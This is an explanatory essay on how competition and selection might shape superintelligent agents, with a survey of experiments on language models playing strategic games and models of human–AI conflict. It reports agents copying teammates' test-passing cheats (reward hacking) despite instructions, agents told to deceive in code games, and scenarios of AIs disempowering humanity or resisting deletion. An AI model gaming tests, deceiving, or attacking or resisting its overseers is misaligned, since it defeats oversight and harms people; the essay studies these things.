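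Suppose seeds fly ten light-years at half the speed of light. The trip takes 20 years, and one seed in 100 survives it. A colony that waits 30 years before launching can build 200 seeds. Two survive on average, so its line doubles in each generation. A colony that launches after 25 years can build only 100 seeds, of which one survives on average. Its line doesn't multiply, but it advances ten light-years every 45 years instead of every 50. After 9,000 years it is 2,000 light-years out, 200 ahead of the slower line. The same reasoning applies whenever more than one of a frontier colony's seeds survives on average. Hanson concludes that at a stable frontier an average of one seed per colony survives, however many the colony launches.

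Frontier colonists would also put a great deal of their resources into tougher seeds. Suppose one plain seed in a trillion survives a journey. A design that halves the death rate per light-year raises that to one in a million, so a million tougher seeds would yield as many survivors, on average, as a trillion plain ones.

Colonists who fall behind keep the preferences that brought their ancestors to the frontier, so they hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves most of the slow-burning trunks.

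Another subscriber, Wei Dai, asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions, leaving their interiors fairly untouched. Hanson doubted the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model. His paper also leaves out slower colonists with different preferences, who might follow the first wave and live on what it left. A second wave at 79% of the first wave's speed would reach only about half the volume, since 0.79³ is roughly 0.49. Hanson thinks a forecaster might safely ignore a wave much slower than that.

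The model describes in detail how colonists behave, such as how soon they leave and how many ships they launch. But it assumes that the most important institution, an authority that enforces claims to distant stars, doesn't exist. With such an authority, colonists could stop to use one star without losing the next. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the mix of personalities among our descendants would depend on how strongly they coordinated during a crucial era. Biologists can make predictions from selection because genes and animals coordinate only locally, within a body or a tribe.

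### Traits that cost too much

If only growth counts in the competition, anything that uses resources without aiding growth will become rarer. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways this could remove most of what people care about.

In one scenario, people copy their minds into computers and hire specialised modules, first for tasks such as arithmetic and later for language and even for decisions about their own lives. Those who insist on doing everything themselves lose out to more efficient competitors. The eventual economy might be richer and more intricate than ours but contain no conscious being to benefit from it. In the other scenario, minds remain conscious but spend all their time on drab, repetitive work, because any time spent on friendship or music would put them behind.

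Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive as displays of quality, like a peacock's tail, because advanced agents could prove their qualities using fewer resources. Lenders, for example, already judge borrowers more by their bank statements than by their Rolex watches.

He also points out that a group can lose a competition either by dying out or by holding a shrinking share of a growing total. The spenders in our example lose in the second way. After 480 periods their share has fallen from a half to an eleventh, but their resources have grown more than a billionfold. Bostrom considers this a disaster too, because the savers use up matter that could have served better purposes. But the two cases lead to very different forecasts, since a world in which the spenders hold an eleventh of everything contains a vast amount of whatever they value.

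Selection could affect behaviour before anyone has lost much. If the spenders foresee that their share will shrink, they may cut their spending now. Forward-looking agents could therefore reach an outcome in a few years that would take blind evolution ages.

Bostrom argues that only a singleton could reliably prevent this, because it would have no neighbours to compete with. One power among several could tax outsourcing and use the money to support conscious minds, but its neighbours would outgrow it unless they did the same. He considers one other possibility, a war in which agents with valued traits join the winning side and secure permanent guarantees from it, but the resulting alliance would itself be a kind of singleton.

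Bostrom presents these scenarios as possibilities. He sees no strong reason to assume either that the most competitive agents will have the traits we value or that they will lack them. He also identifies a singleton as the institution that could stop selection, but leaves open whether anyone will build one.

### Rewriting goals to win allies

If agents can rewrite themselves, competition may change their goals without eliminating any agent. In an earlier example, A won B's trust by rewriting itself so that it would lose 3 units if it broke a promise. Competition for allies could lead agents to make much larger changes of this kind.

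Suppose ten agents with different goals want to join an alliance that has room for seven, and the three left out will die. The alliance accepts the agents whose goals give the most weight to loyalty. If all ten give it half the weight, any agent that raises this to 51% is sure of a place, so the others have to match it. They keep raising the weight until loyalty has nearly all of it. The agents end up almost identical, and three are still left out and die.

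This outcome requires harsh conditions. The agents must need the same scarce resources, have the same technology and die if they fall slightly behind. They must also fail to agree on a limit. All ten would prefer to cap the weight on loyalty at, say, 20%, because seven would survive with or without the cap, and with it they would keep most of their original goals. Each would be tempted to exceed the cap, but a change of goals helps an agent only if others can see it, so exceeding the cap would be harder to hide than many kinds of cheating.

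The original goals might also affect the outcome more than the example suggests. An agent that wants digits of pi has reason to accept a change only if later changes must also lead to more digits. If it allies with an equally powerful agent that loves counting sand, each might come to value both goals equally. The two agents would become alike, but together they would give pi as much weight as before.

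### Races that everyone would stop

Some competition leaves every competitor worse off. Suppose A and B could each claim half of a region slowly, but each can take more by racing. A race burns half the matter in the region, so if both race, each gets a quarter instead of a half. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and they might escape it by reading each other's code or building a joint successor. Because both want the race to stop, better tools for making agreements should help them.

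Agreements help less when one side's goals make it a stronger competitor. The strategy-stealing assumption is that agents with good values can copy any competitor's strategy and so have no built-in disadvantage. The name comes from a proof that the second player in games like noughts and crosses cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it too. In the growth example, the spenders could reinvest everything for 480 periods before starting to spend, and they would then still hold half of the total instead of an eleventh.

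In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined a world where AI systems with goals people don't share control 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. He credits Jessica Taylor with an argument for hoping that humans would then decide how to use at least 99% of the universe. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, all 100 players are in the same position, so each should expect a hundredth of the final influence.

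That symmetry can fail. The AI might be willing to lie or use methods that cause great suffering, while the human groups refuse. If it also cared less about destruction, it could make threats that the others would not. Some agents may have something fragile to protect, and some may worry more than others about what their successors will want.

Even a small loss of this kind adds up if growth continues. Suppose careful agents use a hundredth of their gains to check that their successors share their goals, and so grow 4.95% per period instead of 5%. Careless agents that started at the same size would be ten times as large as the careful ones after about 4,800 periods. But if agents don't check their successors, the successors may have different habits, and may even be careful. So carelessness will spread only if careless agents tend to produce careless successors.

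### Agents that want the race itself

In this debate, a "locust" is an agent that values expansion for its own sake. Locusts pose a harder problem for strategy-stealing because they have no later purpose to save resources for. Suppose a locust and a builder, which wants to fill galaxies with something it values, each hold one galaxy. Either can burn its galaxy to raise its chance of claiming another by ten percentage points. The builder refuses, because it would lose one galaxy to gain a tenth of a galaxy on average. The locust burns its galaxy and gets the better chance. The builder cannot secure a truce by promising to slow down, because the locust doesn't want to slow down.

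The race to claim galaxies has an end, because the expansion of the universe carries distant ones permanently out of reach. Without that limit, any lasting advantage in speed would eventually decide the contest. But suppose the builder's ships carry instructions for using the galaxies afterwards, which slow them by one part in a billion. Over ten billion light-years they would fall only ten light-years behind, far less than the distance between most galaxies.

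The builder can also burn matter early in the race, when a little extra speed wins many galaxies, and stop when few remain. It would then do nearly as well as the locust, unless wasteful burning still gave a large advantage late in the race or the locust could seize galaxies from it later. Nobody knows enough about the engineering of such travel or warfare to rule out either possibility. An authority could forbid anyone to create locusts, but it would need so much power over what others build that it would become a danger itself.

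### Why one kind may not take over

So far, each kind of agent's growth rate has not depended on how common that kind was. In many contests it does, because an agent's success depends on whom it meets. The standard example in biology is the Hawk-Dove game. Two animals want a prize worth 2. A hawk fights for it, and a dove gives way to a hawk or shares with another dove. When two hawks fight, each is equally likely to win the prize or suffer an injury worth −4, so each hawk's average payoff is −1. The table shows the first player's payoff.

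| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

If a share *h* of the population are hawks, a hawk averages −*h* + 2(1 − *h*), or 2 − 3*h*, and a dove averages 1 − *h*. These are equal when *h* is one half. If 60% are hawks, doves do better (0.4 against 0.2) and become more common. If 40% are hawks, hawks do better (0.8 against 0.6) and become more common. The population therefore returns to a half-and-half mix, in which everyone averages 0.5. A population of only doves would average 1, but it wouldn't last, because a hawk that entered it would get 2 and hawks would spread.

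Here we can predict from selection what share of agents will be hawks, but not which ones. That share is the prize divided by the loss from an injury. If the loss were 20, only a tenth would be hawks. If it were less than 2, all of them would be. To predict the share among superintelligences, we would need to know how much their weapons could damage each other.

In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge used this kind of selection to argue that harsh competition among many AI systems would not make them all alike. Plankton compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single "uber-plankton" has replaced the rest. An organism that uses energy for one ability has less for the others, so species specialise. Each new species also creates opportunities for others, and any species that becomes very common puts pressure on the rest to evolve ways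 of countering it. Millidge compares this to people banding together against someone who is taking over.

Plankton are evidence that many designs can coexist, but they don't show that anything we value would survive. Millidge concedes that plankton presumably have no values, and makes a separate argument about cooperation. A group that works together can beat individuals who fight one another, so he thinks competition produced affection and friendship. Anger helps by making people punish cheats, and even envy helps keep any member from becoming too powerful. Societies then turned these drives into ideals such as justice and liberalism, which let large numbers of people work together. Millidge expects that a society of AI systems might invent similar ideals for the same reasons.

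He lists six conditions for this:

- many agents have roughly equal power;
- they can gain by dealing with one another;
- they need ways to prevent cheating and deception;
- they remember how others behaved;
- they can communicate well;
- they lack the computing power to work out the best move every time, and so rely on general rules.

Superintelligences might not meet several of these conditions. If they can reliably read one another's minds, they may not need values that guard against deceit. If they can merge, it becomes unclear who is cooperating with whom. An agent that cares only about paperclips and one that cares only about staplers may have less to trade than two people with many different wants. An agent with enough computing power might calculate exactly when cheating would benefit it instead of following a rule against cheating. One agent might also become far stronger than the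 rest, though Millidge notes that being "more powerful than anybody" is very different from being "more powerful than everybody".

His argument is more convincing about behaviour than about institutions. Competition can reward cooperation in many settings, but it may not determine which rules the cooperating agents follow. The Hawk-Dove game shows why. Suppose each prize has an owner, agents are equally likely to be owners or intruders, and a third strategy fights as an owner and gives way as an intruder. Two agents who follow this strategy never fight and average 1 each, while a hawk or dove that meets one of them averages 0.5. A population that follows it is therefore stable, and has something like property rights without police.

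But the opposite rule, under which intruders fight and owners give way, is just as stable and gives the same averages. An agent that switched rules while the others kept the old one would average 0. Selection can thus produce a convention about ownership, but the payoffs do not determine which one, so the problem of choosing among equilibria remains.

### When competition would stop deciding

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew and they tended to win fights over land. But early farmers were also sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die, and no one could choose a different course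 for everybody.

Modern life may make competition look weaker than it is. Many countries keep practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as heavier restrictions on nuclear power than on fossil fuels. Assadi suggests that technology may be changing too quickly for selection to remove such practices before the best strategy changes again. If technology eventually stopped improving, as Hanson's model assumes it has, selection would have much longer to work.

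Assadi names three conditions that could stop competition from deciding the future. A world government could forbid practices that give an advantage but lead to results nobody wants. Strong coordination among independent powers might achieve the same. For example, in the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved one spot over each day, and they enforced the system themselves. A strong advantage for defenders could let groups ignore their competitors. Before ships could reach remote islands, the people there could keep hunting and gathering whatever farmers did elsewhere. A group that had copied its rivals' strategies during a race would need some such protection before it could safely start using its resources for its own goals.

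Advanced AI might make coordination easier, but Assadi doubts that near-perfect coordination is certain. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write inspection software for an imaginary disarmament treaty. The software had to look honest but accept fake warheads as real. The winning program changed how much of the measurement data it compared, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass. Agents that jointly build a machine to enforce a treaty would have to rule out such tricks.

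If competition is sure to decide the future when all three conditions fail, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage),

where each later probability assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. Someone who puts each of these at 50% should give an evolutionary future a probability of at least 12.5%. To bring this minimum below 1% with three equal probabilities, one would have to be about 79% confident that each condition would hold if the earlier ones failed. The true probability could be higher, because a world government might exist and still not restrain competition.

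Two of the three conditions are institutions, which the selection models mostly assume to be present or absent. Those models can therefore predict how agents would behave if nobody restrained them, but not whether somebody will. To address that question, Assadi looks at long-run trends and finds conflicting evidence. The largest organised groups have grown from single cells to animal societies, and from bands of hunter-gatherers to superpowers. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even one that lasted a million years would rule for only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can still support life.

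## Do today's AI agents behave as game theory predicts?

Researchers have watched language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and coding agents, play tens of thousands of rounds of games. They can't do the same with superintelligences, but these experiments can test Sandberg's 1997 claim that cleverer players should behave more as game theory predicts. The evidence is mixed. Stronger models make fewer moves that an equilibrium rules out, but they are not reliably better at choosing at random, which many equilibria require. In groups, some capable models also copy one another even when the copied behaviour has just earned a penalty.

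### Stronger models make fewer mistakes

Textbook games are a poor test because a model may have read the answers. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a program to generate new two-player card games, in which players bet, bluff and peek at each other's cards. One player's gain is always the other's loss. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 such games. Newer and larger models generally won, and the gap between the best and worst models was 3.3 chips per game overall and 5.6 on the eight hardest games.

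The researchers could calculate an equilibrium for 27 of the games, and they had ten models play 1,080 matches against it. The five frontier models broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. They also checked 66,306 decisions to see whether another move would have earned more if everyone played the rest of the deal according to the equilibrium. In the easiest third of the games, frontier models chose a best move 98% of the time and the weakest models 89%. In the hardest third, the figures were 93% and 69%. GPT-6 Astra chose a best move 99% of the time overall.

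This is the clearest evidence that AI agents play closer to equilibrium as they become more capable, but it comes mostly from the easier games. Only 2 of the 16 games in the hardest third were small enough to score this way.

Breaking even against an equilibrium opponent also doesn't prove that a model is playing the equilibrium itself. In matching pennies, a player who always shows heads breaks even on average against such an opponent, which is the best possible result, but loses every round to one who notices the habit.

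Equilibrium play also isn't always the best strategy against an opponent who doesn't play the equilibrium. In one game with three cards, the equilibrium strategy is to bluff nine times in thirteen when holding the lowest card. GPT-6 Astra worked this out and bluffed against Llama 3.3, a much weaker model that called every time, so it lost six chips on each bluff. It did badly in that game, although it came first overall. Choosing 0, the equilibrium choice in Nagel's guessing game, would have been the same kind of mistake.

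More thinking by the same model also seems to help. Shadarevian and colleagues ran four model families at low and high reasoning effort on identical deals, and the high-effort version won more chips in every family. But the gain was clearly different from zero in only one family, and it came from just three games.

### Choosing at random

At decisions where the equilibrium requires a random choice, Shadarevian and colleagues gave each model the same prompt ten times. No model mixed its answers in the equilibrium proportions, and GPT-6 Astra changed its answer at only 9% of these decisions. On a scale where 0 means a perfect match with those proportions and 1 means no overlap, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.19, compared with 0.07 for the older GPT-5.4 and 0.39 for Llama 3.3. The error ranges for the two GPT models overlap, but there is no sign that the newer one randomised better. Failing to randomise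 did the models little harm in these games. An opponent who knew GPT-6 Astra's habits could have used them to gain about 0.02 chips per deal.

Being predictable can hurt a player more in other games. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, the economist Joshua Foster (2026) tested six models on a version of matching pennies that separates equilibrium reasoning from the attraction of a large prize. Players A and B each show a coin. A wants the coins to match and B wants them to differ. A gets *k* for a match on heads, 2 for a match on tails and 1 otherwise, while B gets 2 if the coins differ and 1 if they match. If B shows heads with probability *q*, A expects *kq* + (1 − *q*) from heads and *q* + 2(1 − *q*) from tails. In equilibrium these are equal, so *q* is 1/*k*. B's payoffs don't depend on *k*, so A must still show heads half the time to make heads and tails equally good for B. Raising A's prize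 therefore changes B's equilibrium behaviour but not A's.

The models did almost the reverse. As A, when *k* was 8 and they reasoned before answering, they chose the equivalent of heads in 95% to 99.7% of replies. In a 2001 experiment with the same ratio of payoffs, 96% of people made the same choice. An opponent who always showed tails would have earned nearly 2 per game against these models, instead of the equilibrium payoff of 1.5. As B, most models showed heads less often when *k* rose from 2 to 4 but hardly changed when it rose to 8. Each model made between 2,160 and 8,640 decisions under each main condition.

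The models' written reasoning suggests that they mostly knew the equilibrium but did not follow it. Foster read samples from three of them, and in all 48 replies the model calculated the equilibrium proportions and then argued for one definite action. One wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, and continued, "But since I have to pick one". In a simpler task, Foster told the models to choose an option with a stated probability, such as one third. When they reasoned first, they almost always chose the likelier option. For one model, Qwen3.8, reasoning raised the average error from 9 to 18 percentage points.

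A tool that supplied random numbers reduced the average error in that task to 3 points or less for every model. It helped less in the game, because some models didn't use it. Gemma 4 requested a number in only 7% of its decisions when A's prize was large. Even with the tool available, an opponent who knew the models' habits could have earned 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six. Foster found no measurable gain against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

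### Bargaining and markets

Shadarevian and colleagues also tested models in a two-player negotiation over four issues in a contract. Each model knew only what the terms were worth to itself and could send non-binding messages. Ten models played 36 pairs of matches, swapping roles within each pair. Models that did better at the card games also tended to claim more of each deal, with a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Card-game performance had a lower rank correlation, 0.54, with the joint value of the deals. So skill seems to help a model claim a larger share more than it helps the two sides increase the deal's total value. With one exception, only the five weaker models ever accepted a deal worth less to them than walking away.

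In a second test, models competed repeatedly as sellers in a market, without being told when the competition would end. All five frontier models did better than average, and all five weaker ones did worse. But the scores compare one seller's earnings with the other's, so we can't tell from them whether two strong sellers both did well at their customers' expense. Neither test measured how far the models were from equilibrium. The results show which models win, but not whether better bargainers converge on any of the bargaining rules that theorists have proposed.

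### When does cooperation pay?

Game theory predicts that players of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma will defect, and recent models do. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, gave six models four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off, and told each model to maximise its own points. The five newer models nearly always defected. They included Qwen3-30B, a small model that did not use extended reasoning, so this behaviour doesn't require much capability. GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

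The researchers then added arrangements under which selfish players can cooperate in equilibrium. The models could play the same partner repeatedly, see a new partner's record, hand their decision to a mediator, or sign a contract with payments that depended on what each player did. The models proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. The table gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, averaged over the games. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which better-scoring models gradually replaced the others. The models made more than 50,000 decisions, but each combination of players and rules ran only three times.

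| Arrangement | Gain achieved | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with one partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with their records | 32% | not tested |
| New partners, with their records and their past partners' records | 23% | not tested |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Capable models thus defected when defection benefited them and mostly cooperated when the rules made cooperation worthwhile. GPT-4o did badly under both mediators and contracts. This supports the claim about capability, but theory alone could not have predicted the results in the table. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, full records, mediators and contracts can each sustain complete cooperation, but that universal defection remains an equilibrium under each. The models came much closer to full cooperation with contracts than with records, and extra information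 about a partner's past partners made them cooperate less.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a counterexample to *CoopEval*. It measured how far models' choices were from equilibrium when each model played against itself in four simple games. In every repeat of the experiment, the three larger models always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when they answered directly, which is as far from equilibrium as possible. However, the paper measures distance from the equilibrium of a single round, and steady cooperation may also be an equilibrium if players remember earlier rounds.

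### Do developers' models have lasting styles?

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) varied how long a repeated prisoner's dilemma was likely to last. In seven tournaments with the same payoffs as the border game, models played one another and standard strategies such as tit for tat. After each of five phases, successful players gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. The models made about 32,000 decisions, and the table shows how often they cooperated.

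| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 85% | 81% | 88% |
| 25% | 47% | 77% | 80% | 87% |
| 75% | not tested | 2% | not tested | 96% |

A chance that the game will end makes future payoffs count for less, as impatience does. If that chance is 75% after each round, a player who meets tit for tat can expect a total of 4 from always cooperating and about 5.3 from always defecting. Gemini 2.5 Flash adjusted by defecting more, while GPT-4o mini cooperated more. Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, and GPT-4o mini fell to zero. The two models were of roughly the same generation, so a general measure of capability would not have predicted which would follow the theory.

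Payne and Alloui-Cros call such patterns "strategic fingerprints". Google's models punished defectors and exploited players who cooperated too readily, OpenAI's kept cooperating, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was the quickest to forgive. But the researchers ran each tournament only once, and OpenAI's style, at least, doesn't seem to have lasted. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2 defected in one-shot games and often defected first in two of the repeated ones. Shadarevian and colleagues found that models of similar strength agreed on moves more often than other pairs did, but models from the same developer did not. So a forecaster who studied one generation of a developer's models could be badly wrong about the next.

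*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that when a game is repeated, agents of a certain kind eventually play almost as an equilibrium requires, if their initial beliefs do not rule out what actually happens. This condition resembles Kalai and Lehrer's "grain of truth" condition. The proof does not show which equilibrium the agents will approach.

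### Models that read strategies

Reading an opponent's strategy should help only an agent that understands it. In one of Shadarevian and colleagues' tests, models played card games against fixed programs, sometimes with a description of the program. On five solved games, the researchers scored each model from 0 for the worst possible reply to 1 for the best. The description raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.81 to about 1, but Llama 3.3's score stayed at 0.53.

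Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could understand 239 programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by name. Mistral Small, a weaker model, was right 40% of the time when it answered at once and 80% when it reasoned step by step.

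The researchers then had copies of one model, Kimi-K2, write programs that could read each other's code. In each of ten runs, the agents rewrote their programs over ten rounds after seeing their opponent's last program and the results. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceit, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents gained only moderately from the honest ones. In a simulation of long-run selection, a population playing the prisoner's dilemma could end up all honest or all deceptive, depending on the initial mix. In a more complicated game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

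The agents also made less use of transparency than theory allows. Their programs examined the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which rely only on the history of play. Their training data may have included evidence that tit for tat works well.

Strategies can also be readable without being code. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) wrote nine strategies in ordinary English for a game in which one player, the dictator, can read the recipient's strategy before either splitting 60 units equally or taking them all. Claude Opus 4.6 decided what the strategies implied in each of the 81 pairings, including pairings of a strategy with itself. One other model agreed with it on 79 pairings, and another on 78.

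A strategy that shared only with those who would share with it scored highest, with 59.1 points, ahead of always sharing (48.1) and always taking (40.4). This ranking depends partly on Glass's payoffs, in which receiving a share is worth about five times what a player gives up by sharing. If sharing were worth less than half as much to each player as taking everything, always taking would spread instead.

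Even among strategies that all punished exploiters, Glass found two stable outcomes. One strategy also punished players who shared with everyone, because their sharing sustained exploiters. Another protected those players by punishing anyone who would take from them. Under strong selection, about 80% of 2,000 random starting mixes led to a population without unconditional sharers, and the rest led to one that protected them.

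Claude judged the strategies but did not choose them, so the tournament is not evidence of how models themselves prefer to play. It does show a model deciding an outcome that the strategies left open. If two players each share only if the other would, both sharing and both taking are consistent with their strategies. Two FairBots cooperate in such a case because of Löb's theorem. In the tournament, the players shared because of how Claude read their instructions, and a judge that read them differently might have had both take.

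### Copying a teammate's cheat

Game theory predicts agents' behaviour least accurately when they work in groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so they could pass it only by cheating, for example with code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. They were instructed not to cheat and to report any problem they could not solve honestly.

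When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could read one another's work, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some of this may be a sensible response to incentives, because agents could learn from the label what earned acceptance. Of 68 single agents given one sentence explaining that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had neither that sentence nor any earlier work to read.

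Incentives do not fully explain why agents copy cheats. In one experiment, the record also included an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, but a player who only weighed payoffs should have had little reason to copy a cheat that had just led to a penalty. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that a cheat may show agents how to cheat as well as signal that cheating is allowed. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, and the teammate's code showed agents a way to pass it.

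The order of events also mattered. After an honest agent posted a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one already accepted in the record. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. The share who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A forecaster would therefore have to know what an agent had seen as well as its goals.

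The habit of cheating did not always last. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times, never copied it, and reported the faulty test every time. Capability alone probably does not explain the difference. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude Opus model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Training and the details of the task may matter more.

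### Why superintelligences might behave differently

Today's models learned from human writing, and some of their errors look human. The large prize in Foster's game attracted them about as strongly as it attracts people, and Vaid's agents followed the group much as people do. A superintelligence that had learned mostly from its own experience might not have these tendencies.

Models may also recognise famous games. Tewolde and colleagues found that the models they tested did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect that one reason could be how often it appears in training data. This matters less for the new card games. Shadarevian and colleagues predicted how well ten models would do on ten further games before anyone had played them, and the predicted rankings had a 0.96 correlation with the actual ones. The strongest models' lead was no smaller in games that were less like poker.

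Many of the experiments also used copies of a single model. Every programmer in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games ran on Kimi-K2, and about four fifths of Vaid's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Models from rival developers are also trained on much of the same text. Agents with so much in common may coordinate or copy one another more readily than superintelligences with separate histories would. Researchers usually told the models what to maximise, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a superintelligence would have stable goals of its own.

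The failure to randomise is probably the least likely to persist, because a random-number tool nearly eliminated it when models knew the right proportions and used the tool. The danger of relying on copies could last much longer. Foster points out that an opponent who learns one model's habits can use them against every other user of that model. A superintelligence that ran as a million copies would face the same risk if rivals could observe some of them.

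The rules of the game should also matter among superintelligences. In *CoopEval*, the same models with the same instructions went from defecting to mostly cooperating once they could make contracts. The proofs about such arrangements do not depend on how intelligent the players are.

Agents at any level of ability can also learn from what others have done without being punished. Vaid's agents often copied cheats that had been penalized, which a superintelligence might not do. But if one superintelligence seized territory and nobody responded, another would have better evidence that seizing territory is worthwhile. A forecaster who knew only their payoffs would not foresee that change.

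## What do the models say about the place of humans?

A few writers have built models that include humans alongside far more capable superintelligences. These models reach very different conclusions, and changing a single assumption can often reverse one.

### An economy where nobody buys from anyone

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes people and AI agents who trade using a fixed amount of money. Each agent chooses what fraction of its money to spend on each seller's products and never changes that split. It can also spend money on producing for itself, in which case it keeps the money. Its payoff is the money it holds in the long run multiplied by the average benefit it gets per unit spent.

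Suppose A and B each start with half the money. An agent gets a benefit of 1 from each unit of money it spends producing for itself and 1.8 from each unit it spends buying from the other. The table shows what happens if each spends either everything or nothing on the other's products.

| | B buys from A | B buys nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A buys from B** | 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 1 |
| **A buys nothing** | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

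This is a prisoner's dilemma. If A stops buying while B continues, A ends up with all the money, so both stop, although both would gain from trade. If buying brought a benefit of 3 instead of 1.8, mutual trade would give each agent 1.5 and neither would want to stop. In general, an agent that trades fully ends up with half the money it could have hoarded, so trade lasts only if spending a unit brings at least twice the benefit of keeping it.

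Cai and colleagues prove that, even then, refusing to trade remains an equilibrium for any number of agents. If nobody buys from A, any money A spends on others never comes back. A eventually has no money and a payoff of 0, however good the products were.

A highly capable agent can have more trouble finding customers than an ordinary one. Another theorem by Cai and colleagues has two AIs and two humans, and every buyer gets more for its money from either AI than from either human. The AIs therefore never buy from the humans, so the humans never get back what they pay the AIs. A human who spent a tenth of their money on AI products each period, and earned nothing back, would have about a tenth of it left after 22 periods. Cai and colleagues conclude that no equilibrium includes trade between AIs and humans.

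This result depends on assuming that only the distant future matters. Suppose a human can spend a unit of money on buying from an AI and get 10 units of benefit, or spend it on producing at home and get 1 unit per period forever. With a discount factor of *d*, producing at home is worth 1/(1 − *d*). This is less than 10 if *d* is below 0.9, so a human that impatient would buy from the AI and accept being poor later. Cai and colleagues plan to add discounting in future work.

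The result also changes if a tax returns some of the money to humans. Suppose the AIs must pay humans a fifth of their money each period. If we treat the humans as one agent and the AIs as another, the humans' long-run payoff is 1 if they buy nothing and about 1.67 if they spend everything on AI products. The AIs and their products are the same as before, but humans do better by buying whenever the tax is above one ninth. The model doesn't specify who would enforce the tax.

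An AI without customers could still be strong, because it could produce everything it needed itself. In the model, this is why it never buys from humans. The model leaves out land and energy, which AIs might take by force. Suppose humans hold resources worth 1 unit to the AIs, and the AIs are certain to win a war but would lose 0.02 units fighting it. If they have no trade with humans to lose, they gain 0.98 by attacking. Both sides would still prefer a settlement, as rivals usually do, but the AIs would accept only one that left humans at most 2% of the resources. If trade with humans were worth more than 0.98 to the AIs, they would have a reason not to attack.

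### Legal rights that make trade possible

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law could create such a reason. Their model has two players, humans and AIs, each acting as a single agent. Each side can leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower it permanently. The payoffs are a thousand times those of the border game. Each side would get 3,000 if neither attacked, but both attack and get 1,000 each. The model covers AIs that might defeat humanity but are not certain to.

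Current law makes the conflict worse because it treats AIs as property. An owner may delete or retrain an AI that pursues its own goals, and the state will back the owner. Legal penalties would not deter an AI that already expects this, because it has little more to fear.

Giving AIs a right not to be deleted might make humans safer. Humans could still make the AIs work, and Salib and Goldstein suppose that the payoffs would then be 3,500 for humans and 1,500 for AIs. The AIs would obey, since rebelling would bring them only 1,000. Humans would be less safe if they became kinder and left the AIs alone, because the AIs could then get 5,000 by attacking.

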